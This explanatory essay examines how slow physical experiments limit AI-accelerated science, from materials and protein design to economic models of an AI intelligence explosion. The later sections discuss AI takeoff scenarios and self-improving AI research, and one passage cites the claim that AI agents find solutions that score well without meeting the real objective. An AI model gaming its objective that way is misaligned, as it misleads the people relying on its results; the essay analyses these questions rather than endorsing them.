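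Extra knowledge improves the choice of experiments. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), methods that also used the identity of the crystals in each sample outperformed one that chose experiments by uncertainty alone. After 100 experiments, the best method's expected result was twice as good as that of random search. Simulation can also supply such knowledge. In another crossed-barrel study, an optimiser that began with a computer simulation of the stresses needed a tenth as many physical tests as one that began without it. Because the tests could correct its errors, the simulation only had to be better than starting with no information; it didn't have to be accurate enough to replace the tests.

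### Fewer experiments can take longer

An acceleration factor compares the number of experiments needed, not the time they take. Suppose a durability test takes six months, and a laboratory needs either 60 randomly chosen tests or ten chosen by an optimiser. With 60 machines, it can finish the random tests in six months by running them all at once. The optimiser uses each result to choose the next test, so its ten tests must run one after another and take five years, though they use much less material.

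Laboratories can compromise by choosing several tests at a time. Two rounds of 15 tests would take a year and need only 15 machines, provided the laboratory used the first round's results well in choosing the second. Choosing tests one at a time works best when tests are quick or when there is only one machine.

Los Alamos National Laboratory hopes to refine nuclear data faster by choosing experiments as a set. Nuclear data describe how atomic nuclei react with particles such as neutrons, and reactor engineers, doctors and weapons laboratories use them. AI picks experiments that complement one another, and teams run them in parallel instead of in sequence. According to the laboratory's *Finding the best experiment combinations to refine nuclear data* (2025), this method "has the potential" to shorten the work from 25 years to three.

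That figure is a projection. In a trial at two facilities, scientists took the measurements the tool had selected, and by July 2025 they were analysing some of the data. The trial shows that people can carry out such a plan, but only a complete data set could show whether the plan takes three years.

*AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) describes an earlier Los Alamos project that used Bayesian optimisation to design a single experiment. The software suggested a design, scientists simulated it, and the software used the result to suggest a better one. The team could repeat this many times before building anything. They ran the physical experiment in early 2023, measuring each of its two arrangements for about ten minutes. Project members thought such methods could produce a new library of nuclear data in three years instead of ten.

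The starting points of 25 and ten years probably measure different things, since ten years is the usual gap between new libraries. Either way, each measurement takes only ten minutes, so most of those years must go on design, preparation, scheduling, analysis and checking. AI may well shorten several of those.

### Proteins and the value of cheap tests

In November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory tests of proteins that its GPT-6.2 model had designed to attach, or *bind*, to five target proteins. Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body. OpenAI's own account, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reports evidence of binding for all five targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs sent to the laboratory (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised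 models supplied their chemical sequences and helped to choose which to test, so the hit rate reflects the whole process rather than GPT-6.2 alone.

About one in nine of the protein designs tested was a binder. That rate is useful because a laboratory can make and test hundreds of small proteins together and discard the failures. If every design had the same 10.9 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, a laboratory would need to test 26 designs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one binder. At the National Ignition Facility, which fires ten full shots a year, 26 tests would take more than two and a half years.

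The average cost of a success is the cost of a test divided by the hit rate, so doubling the hit rate saves as much as halving the cost of a test. The specialised protein-design model RFdiffusion had a hit rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, though in a separate set of experiments. At that rate, 15 designs would give the same 95 per cent chance. Running eleven fewer tests makes little difference to a laboratory that runs hundreds at once, but it would save a lot of time if each test took a month.

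Some targets will be harder than the average hit rate suggests. At a hit rate of 2 per cent, a laboratory would need to test 149 designs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit.

In its second set of tests, OpenAI started from antibodies that already worked and generated new sequences for parts of them. Among redesigned nanobodies, a small type of antibody, 128 of 182 (70 per cent) bound their targets. Among redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66 per cent) still bound theirs. Both rates are about six times the rate in the first set, which fits the general pattern that predictions are more accurate close to something already tested.

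凤凰网 also reports that a newer internal OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion on a computer-scored design test, by 43.7 per cent to 27.8. Laboratories have yet to check that advantage. A molecule that binds to its target must still pass much harder tests to become a drug. Du writes in *The Scientist and the Simulator* that a single biology experiment can take months and cost millions of dollars, and that more than 90 per cent of drugs that work in mice fail in people. Cheap early tests can produce promising molecules faster than laboratories can run the expensive later tests on them.

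### Large programmes in late 2026

*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the US government's year-old Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. That requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, which is modest compared with the claims often made for AI in science. The programme's other goals are bolder. Its head, Darío Gil, wants quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

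So far the public evidence is mostly about money and projects. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI in science, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). By October 2026 the first year's cohort had reached 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The department also chose four projects, led by national laboratories, to develop robots and automation for experiments (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation*, 2026).

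Gil told FedScoop that the programme would show "quite a lot of results this year". Counting awards would not demonstrate such results, because a project can win funding without saving any experiments. To show that productivity had doubled, the department would need to state how it measures productivity and what the starting figure was. Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. If those reports are right, a fair account of the programme's gains would have to subtract the research that the money would otherwise have funded.

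Companies are building their own robotic laboratories. Du names Lila Sciences, where AI designs experiments and robots run them, and Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers founded to make new materials. Lila says Genesis has selected three of its proposals for first-phase awards. These examples do not yet show a measured saving like those in the benchmarks.

The case for larger gains depends on combining several savings. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, suggest that autonomous laboratories could speed up discovery by 10 to 100 times. Simple arithmetic makes the lower end believable. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week does 4.2 times as much as a person working 40, and if choosing experiments well also cuts the number needed sixfold, the work goes about 25 times faster. But this assumes that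 a person's working hours set the pace. If a sample has to spend a week in a furnace, it already heats through nights and weekends, so a robot would not shorten that step.

Shin and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also report that a typical search for a new material may involve more than ten facilities and require months of manual coordination. Software that books instruments, moves data and prepares the next step could remove much of this delay without any advance in chemistry. Those months may be among the easiest to save, though facilities would first have to agree on common procedures.

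### Experiments that remain slow

Automation does least for experiments whose length depends on the thing under study. Some typical durations, several of them simple arithmetic from common test conditions, are:

| Work | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| Fatigue test: 10 million loads at 20 a second | 6 days |
| Fatigue test: 1 billion loads at 20 a second | 19 months |
| Battery life test: 1,000 cycles of 4 hours | 5½ months |
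| Test of hot metal under load for 100,000 hours | 11 years |
| Growing a large crystal for a fusion laser | 2 months to 2 years |
| Building a major research facility | 10 years or more |
| Taking a new material from research to first use | 10 to 20 years |

A robot can load the specimen and record when it breaks, but it can't make the specimen break sooner. Choosing experiments better does reduce the number of tests. In two of the benchmarks that Adesiji and colleagues list, optimisers searching old data for long-lived batteries needed two to five times fewer tests than random choice, though each battery still had to go through its cycles.

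Engineers can sometimes speed up the wear itself. Ultrasonic machines load a metal specimen about 20,000 times a second, which cuts the time for a billion loads from 19 months to 14 hours. But the rapid vibration can heat the metal, and some materials fail differently at such speeds. As with artificially aged plutonium, engineers have to show that the damage is the same, usually by running some slow tests for comparison.

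Crystals grow at a rate set by heat and chemistry, and forcing them to grow faster tends to leave flaws. The National Ignition Facility's laser uses crystals cut from blocks that once took about two years to grow. Before the facility opened, Livermore and its partners developed a method that took about two months. The gain came from better control of the solution in which the crystals grew, rather than from robots. AI might find similar improvements for other materials, but each attempt to improve a two-month process still takes two months unless the crystal fails early.

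Large facilities take longer still. The National Ignition Facility broke ground in 1997 and opened twelve years later, in 2009. AI could help with the design, permits and schedule, but crews would still have to pour concrete and suppliers would still have to make thousands of precise parts. Robotic laboratories, which are meant to speed up experiments, will also take time to build. Du expects them to require a lot of capital and years of refinement.

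Scaling up manufacture is slow partly because a large batch can behave differently from a small one. Heat escapes easily from a gram of powder but may build up inside a tonne, and an impurity that was harmless in the laboratory can ruin a production run. A manufacturer therefore has to build a pilot plant, run it long enough to learn how often batches fail, and fix the causes. Buyers such as aircraft makers then want fatigue tests on material from the finished production line, because the laboratory's samples came from a different process. When the US government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that new materials typically took 10 to 20 years to go from research to first use, and aimed to halve that.

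## Whether greater intelligence needs fewer experiments

Those ten to twenty years apply to research in which people choose the tests and interpret the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks that people learn very little from what they observe and that a much better thinker could learn as much from far fewer observations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence needs fewer experiments in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Its humans, who have an average IQ of 140, see stars flickering at one bit a second. After about six weeks, they have received some four million bits, which encode a picture of another universe. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives. By the fifth picture they can predict what they will see, and eventually they outwit the senders, who think so slowly that half a billion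 human years pass in three of their days. The humans represent a fast AI, and the senders represent people today.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

### How much a falling apple shows

Yudkowsky accepts that data can show only so much, but he thinks people are far from that limit. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are.

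Suppose exactly one of 1,000 components is faulty. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. A cleverer engineer gives each component a ten-digit binary number and runs ten tests, one for each digit. The first test covers every component whose first digit is 1, the second covers every component whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of passes and failures gives the faulty component's number, and all ten tests can run at once. But no engineer, however clever, could guarantee finding the fault in nine tests, because nine pass-or-fail results can form only 512 patterns.

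A webcam frame contains millions of bits, and twenty well-chosen ones would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million. But Yudkowsky also notes that a bit is useless if it isn't correlated with the quantity in question. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal bases a reply on this point, arguing that a 400-megapixel camera captures no more than a cheap one when the lens cap is on.

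In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, so two falling apples should drift together. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, each moves about 1.3 billionths of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, or about a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. (The distance titotal gives is about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing by the mass, which doesn't affect the argument.) By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force of the other apple's gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the gravity between two objects in the 1790s, but he used 160-kilogram balls and a special balance shielded from draughts.

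titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely. On a milder reading it would only have thought of the theory, which is more believable but also less useful. Suppose that it rates simpler theories as more likely, and that general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory. General relativity then starts out about a million times less likely, and a video that fits both theories equally well leaves the odds unchanged.

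In the story, great intelligence saves the humans many experiments, but they still need new data, and somebody has to do the experiments that provide it. After years of work on the first picture, two theories of it survive, and the cleverest people alive can't decide between them. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take just over two minutes to arrive, refute one of the theories. The third picture forces a major change to the other. Later the humans read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the senders' experiments than the senders had.

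### Ways round a slow test

Yudkowsky has since made a more practical argument with Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page of its online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that minds a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster. But it lists ways to avoid waiting for a slow test:

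- notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, or use simulation;
- find a faster test that is just as reliable;
- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel;
- combine several tests in one and untangle the results by thinking;
- build a device that does the experiments faster;
- build something that works whichever of the likely answers is true.

Scientists already use most of these. Accelerated ageing of plutonium was a faster test, and pooling components was a way to combine tests. People also think harder when trials are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software engineers, who release unfinished programs and fix them later, with the builders of space probes, who try to get everything right before launch. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly on its first attempt, in December 2021 and January 2022, too far away for anyone to repair it. But its builders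 had tested it on the ground for years, and after one test in 2018 they found fasteners had come loose.

Running quick tests in parallel helps only with random errors. If each test has a random error σ and all of them share a further error b, the typical error in the average of n tests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2}$$

If each test has a random error of 20 per cent and all the tests share an error of 10 per cent, a single test is typically wrong by 22 per cent and the average of a hundred tests by 10.2 per cent. Ten thousand tests would still leave an error of 10 per cent. Someone has to compare the quick test with the slow one at least a few times to remove the shared error.

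Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the last method on their list with GPS satellites. They say engineers unsure about relativity gave the satellites two clocks, one corrected for it and one not. The satellite that first tested the idea, in 1977, actually had a caesium clock with a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. They ran it uncorrected for about 20 days and found that it gained 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a prediction of 446.5. The engineers did not have to settle the question before launch, but they still did the experiment. This approach also fails if nobody has thought of the right answer. The designers of the Millennium Bridge could have allowed for ten estimates of its vertical movement and still have had to close it, because it swayed sideways.

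A more careful version of the argument is that AI systems would use experiments mainly to correct their simulators. Once a simulator was accurate, engineers could use it for thousands of designs without testing each one. The number of experiments would then depend on how many kinds of error the simulator had, and there could be far fewer of these than designs. This is plausible for a family of similar designs. It is less plausible for unfamiliar ones, because the simulator would have to extrapolate, and a neural network trained on measurements of weak storms did not learn how strong ones behave. Some faults also take months to appear, so the simulator's errors may be slow to find.

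A stronger search is also more affected by a simulator's errors. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real objective. Picking the top scorer favours candidates that the simulator overrates, even when the agent isn't gaming the score. Suppose that the candidates' true qualities and the simulator's errors each follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The top scorer among 100 candidates will score about 3.5 on average, but its true quality will be about 1.8. The top scorer among a million will score about 6.9 and have a true quality of about 3.4. The bigger search finds a better candidate but overestimates it by about twice as much.

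### What else progress depends on

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats intelligence as one factor of production among several. More of it may help little when another factor is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He suggests five factors that could limit intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects it to be held back heavily at first and then to get around many of the obstacles, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on animals.

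For example, he thinks talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at ten times the present rate or more. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. He says it had been known since the 1980s, but scientists took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

The history of CRISPR gives mixed support to the idea that greater intelligence needs fewer experiments. Researchers found these repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005, several groups noticed in databases that the material between the repeats matched viruses, and they proposed a link with immunity. An experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed the link in 2007, and experiments in the following years identified the parts scientists used to make the gene-editing tool in 2012. A quicker thinker might have spotted the match as soon as enough viral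 sequences were available, but there were too few in 1987.

Clever people sometimes remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Most of the mapping was done in the last two years, using improved methods. Tomašev and colleagues add that the cost of reading a genome has since fallen by several orders of magnitude. They contrast this with the cost of developing an approved drug, which has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation, despite much better computational design. A sequencing machine can be redesigned to read DNA faster, but a clinical trial has to wait for patients to enrol and then to get better or worse.

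### Three kinds of question

Whether intelligence can replace an experiment depends on why the answer is unknown. Known laws and existing data may already settle the question. They may settle it in principle, but only through a calculation that is too large to run. Or the data may fit several answers equally well.

#### Questions that existing data settle

Mercury's orbit is the best case for Yudkowsky and Soares. The long axis of the orbit turns slowly, and Newton's theory leaves about 43 arcseconds of the turn per century unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree. General relativity gives the extra turn in each orbit, in radians, as

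$$\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1 - e^2)}$$

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius, and e is its eccentricity, which measures how stretched it is. The formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds.

Astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons before 1915, so Einstein had nothing to adjust, and the match is strong evidence even though the data were old. Yudkowsky and Soares call the demand for new observations a crutch for people who fool themselves with hindsight. They are right about a formula like this one, but a simulation with dozens of adjustable inputs can be tuned to match known results, so aviation regulators have good reason to insist on predictions made before the test.

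The old data also exposed a mistake in an earlier version of Einstein's theory. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used that version to calculate Mercury's extra turn and got 18 arcseconds. Einstein's 1911 prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight was also wrong, at half the later value. War and cloud spoiled attempts to check it during an eclipse in 1914, and by the time astronomers succeeded in 1919, he had corrected it by thinking. Mercury was better evidence for the final theory than the 1919 eclipse. The two instruments that the astronomers relied on gave 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, against a prediction of 1.75, and they set aside a third that gave 0.93. Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the eclipse's agreement with the theory when they call it precise.

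Le Verrier had reported the discrepancy in 1859, but it wasn't explained for another 56 years. A much faster thinker might have explained it decades sooner. More ordinary questions of this kind are common, such as whether a "new" crystal is already in a database or whether other footbridges have swayed.

#### Questions that cost too much to compute

A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape. In principle the laws of physics determine the shape, but a direct simulation has to recalculate the forces on every atom at each step, and each step covers only about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps, and many proteins take longer than that to fold.

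Yudkowsky's humans solve the aliens' version of this problem with about a century of thought. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the real one for single proteins, but it did so by learning from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured since the 1970s. It now often predicts in minutes a structure that used to take months to measure. So AI has already replaced many experiments of this kind, although it relied on half a century of earlier ones to do so.

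Greater intelligence is likely to help most here. Nobody doubts the underlying law, so the experiment mainly substitutes for a calculation, and a better algorithm could make the experiment unnecessary. Researchers can test a proposed shortcut against full calculations of small cases before using it on large ones, though they would still want some measurements of the large cases.

#### Questions on which existing data are silent

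Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where many theories extend the accepted one but accelerators haven't produced the data to choose between them. Suppose one theory adds a particle whose mass corresponds to 50 times the energy of the collisions measured so far. Its effect on those collisions typically shrinks with the square of that ratio, to 0.04 per cent. If the measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, they fit the theories with and without the particle almost equally well. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would require an error about 75 times smaller. Random errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take about 5,600 times as many collisions.

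An AI could look for neglected measurements that are more sensitive to the particle, or design a cheaper accelerator, but it could not get the answer by studying the existing results for longer. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues point out that records of what happened under past conditions can't show, without further assumptions, what would happen if someone changed those conditions.

Some forecasts are limited by data rather than computing power. In calculations of the inner planets' orbits, small errors grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position would put a forecast for 100 million years from now out by 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To forecast 200 million years ahead equally well, astronomers would have to know that position to within 1.5 billionths of a metre. Amodei expects even a very powerful AI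 to see only marginally further ahead in such systems. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence as saying that, past a certain point in a forecast, more computing power doesn't help because uncertainty dominates.

Engineers can often avoid this difficulty. Aircraft designers add controls that respond to gusts, so they don't have to predict every gust, and they avoid designs that would magnify small errors. Clever designers benefit from being able to choose which questions need answering, but someone who has to certify an old warhead has less freedom to do so.

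### Why mathematics moved faster

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two mathematicians with a computer found that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Finding the counterexample took almost 200 years, but anyone with a calculator can check it in a minute. The result is only about numbers, so no measurement could affect it.

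Many proofs are too long to check by hand, but mathematicians can write them in a language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and often supplied a machine-checkable version of the proof. An AI can also use the checker as it works, trying thousands of arguments and discarding the failures within minutes. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to speed up science most in fields where a computer can check the results.

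This kind of checking corresponds to verification, not validation. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether an equation describes a real bridge. The advances in mathematics should therefore help most with questions that take too much computation to answer, where a new algorithm could be more useful than a new laboratory. They help much less when the equation is missing a term.

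Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to be transformative but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than AI's own abilities will. They have some stake in this view because the article announces their new institute for studying such bottlenecks. They also link to Amodei's essay as an example of the belief that superintelligence will overcome bottlenecks, which is a little unfair because the essay itself lists five.

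Their distinction between checkable and open-ended questions differs from the one between thinking and experimenting. Whether a fusion shot ignites is checkable, but the National Ignition Facility can test it only about ten times a year. Deciding which of several odd results deserves a year of laboratory time is open-ended, even if all the data are already on a computer. Physical research involves both slow experiments and open-ended judgments, and these difficulties probably make each other worse. AI systems improve quickly at tasks they can attempt thousands of times with a reliable score, and slow experiments provide little such practice.

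## How slow experiments limit the speed of an AI takeoff

AI research gives AI systems more of that practice than physical science does, because nearly all of its experiments run on computers. A researcher can test an idea for a better training method by training a model with it and measuring how well the model performs, without having to melt an alloy or wait for patients to recover. Many forecasters therefore expect a takeoff to begin in AI research. They disagree about how fast it would go and how soon it would reach work that needs laboratories and factories.

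### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The paper describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods and other ways to get more from the same chips. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

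| Loop | Physical experiments needed | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Almost none | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Yes, to develop materials, processes and machines | Refitting factories and making the new chips: many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Yes, to develop robots and factories | Building chip factories: years | 80% |

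Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 90 per cent if all three loops run together. They call their percentages very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation.

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate that doubling the research effort gives 1.2 doublings of efficiency, so the same chips could run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, who would finish the next doubling sooner. But the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings. At 0.4, the chips could run only 1.3 times as many researchers, and progress would slow down.

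A software-only takeoff could begin without physical experiments because AI companies already own the chips on which they test ideas and can record their researchers at work to train the AI systems that replace them. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and engineers have to test new hardware in the physical world.

Training a small model is also a better test than simulating a bridge, because the small model is a real AI system and its score contains no model discrepancy. Extrapolation can still go wrong, since a method that helps a small model may not help one a thousand times larger.

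In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that, in an AI takeoff, better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years.

### How much time experiments leave

For research that does need a laboratory, a simple formula shows how the time spent on experiments limits the gain from faster thinking. Computer engineers use a version of it, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program:

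$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{r\,a} + \dfrac{1-s}{k}}$$

Here *s* is the share of a project's time spent on experiments. Thinking becomes *k* times faster, the number of experiments falls by a factor of *r*, and each experiment speeds up by a factor of *a*.

Suppose a project spends half its time on experiments, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. If the experiments don't change (r and a are both 1), the project goes about twice as fast. If AI also cuts the number of experiments fivefold and doubles the speed of each, the project goes about 18 times as fast.

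These values are illustrative, as are those in the next table, which keeps the thinking 100 times faster.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Speedup if experiments don't change | Speedup if they take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 53 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 18 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |

Once thinking is this fast, speeding it up further adds little. In the project that runs 18 times as fast, infinitely fast thinking would raise the speedup only to 20, while doubling the speed of each experiment again would raise it to 33. From then on, greater intelligence helps mainly by making experiments shorter or unnecessary.

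A field's slowest necessary experiments limit its progress more than its typical ones do, so averages can be misleading. Suppose half of the experimental time goes to quick syntheses that a robot can do ten times as fast, and the other half goes to durability tests that take as long as before. The project then goes only 3.6 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that thinking and experiments never overlap, and that halving the number of experiments halves the time they take. A laboratory that already runs its experiments in parallel saves money by running fewer, but not much time.

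### The economists' version

Economists often use a formula in which more of one input can partly replace another. They call it the CES model, for constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to research, it combines thinking, L, with experiments, E:

$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Output is the pace of progress, and all three quantities start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily thinking and experiments can replace each other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either eventually stops the other from helping. With E fixed at 1 and L growing without limit, the term containing L shrinks toward zero, and output can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes $\sqrt{LE}$, which grows without limit as L does.

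| ρ | Output with 100 times the thinking | With 100,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

The row for ρ = −1 matches the time formula when experiments take half the time and nothing about them changes. A value of ρ closer to zero means people or AI systems can find more ways to make do with the experiments they have. The rows differ much less at a hundredfold increase in thinking than at a hundred-thousandfold one, so an early speedup would be weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

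In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse model technology as a whole with a formula that sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. They raise the amount of thinking to the power 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. If nothing were lost to duplicated work or to ideas getting harder to find, 27 times as much thinking would make progress ten times faster with no new laboratories, fitting a century of progress into a decade. They accept that there may be a fixed lag of a few years between research and results, but argue that it would only delay the rapid progress.

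That is true of a lag that occurs only once, but if each round of research has to wait for the previous round's results, the lag recurs every time. The 70 per cent figure also reflects how organisations divide their budgets today, when thinking and equipment grow more or less together, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if thinking grew 27-fold and equipment didn't grow at all.

### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

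Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, puts economists' estimates of ρ for other industries between −1.2 and −0.15. These values would cap AI software progress at about 2 to 100 times its current pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had used a value of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which gives a cap of about six times the current pace. But estimates from manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

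Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought more of it per researcher. The size of that response shows how easily computing and researchers can replace each other.

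They measured this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, there is no ceiling. When they treated computing power as the input, the estimate was 2.58, so researchers could easily make up for a shortage of it. When they counted only experiments close in size to the company's largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

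The two results differ because computing became cheaper while the largest models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of full-sized experiments in every year, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changing that number. Another estimate is that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, though the two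 sources may define their categories differently.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, 2026) avoids having to know ρ by estimating how much a better AI model raises the productivity of AI research, whatever the reason. It measures capability with an index published by Epoch AI. By its calculation, progress would accelerate without any growth in people or computing if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Based on reports of how much faster AI makes engineers, it estimates that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

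They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect has been growing and could pass the threshold soon. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Companies could replace much of the guesswork by publishing how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could stall. If a training system has two necessary parts that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most where results are easy to check. AI might also get rapidly better at improving AI but not at most other work.

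*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the tasks that make up AI research. Tasks that only people can do cap total output, so running more AI researchers on the same chips isn't enough. The AI systems also have to become able to do those tasks. By design, the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could impose a further limit.

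### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

Davidson thinks that economists' estimates make the bottleneck in AI research look too severe. Most studies of other industries observed ratios of labour to equipment that varied only about twofold, while a takeoff would multiply the amount of thinking by many powers of ten. Extrapolating that far from the data can mislead economists as it does engineers, but the true ceiling might be lower than the estimates suggest as well as higher.

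He also argues that industries find better ways to use a plentiful input over time, so estimates made over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks. People may take decades to reorganise a factory, but fast AI systems might reorganise their own research in days or weeks. The economists' figures also leave out the effect of making workers cleverer. A small survey he cites suggests that this effect matters. The median guess of the eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would go about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

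His most important argument is that research needs experiments rather than computing power as such. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. E would then grow during the takeoff instead of staying at 1. Physical research has no close equivalent, because a better theory of alloys doesn't let a furnace heat twice as many samples.

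A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better software doesn't provide more of those. Davidson replies that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips. But total research effort grew enormously over the same decade, which could have hidden the effect of that fall.

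The history of AI's main inventions gives the sceptics some support. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed past inventions and ran small tests. The team found that the largest advances took a lot of computing to develop and validate, so researchers could not have just found them in small models and scaled them up. However, people made those advances while computing was growing fast, and a better researcher with less computing might have found others.

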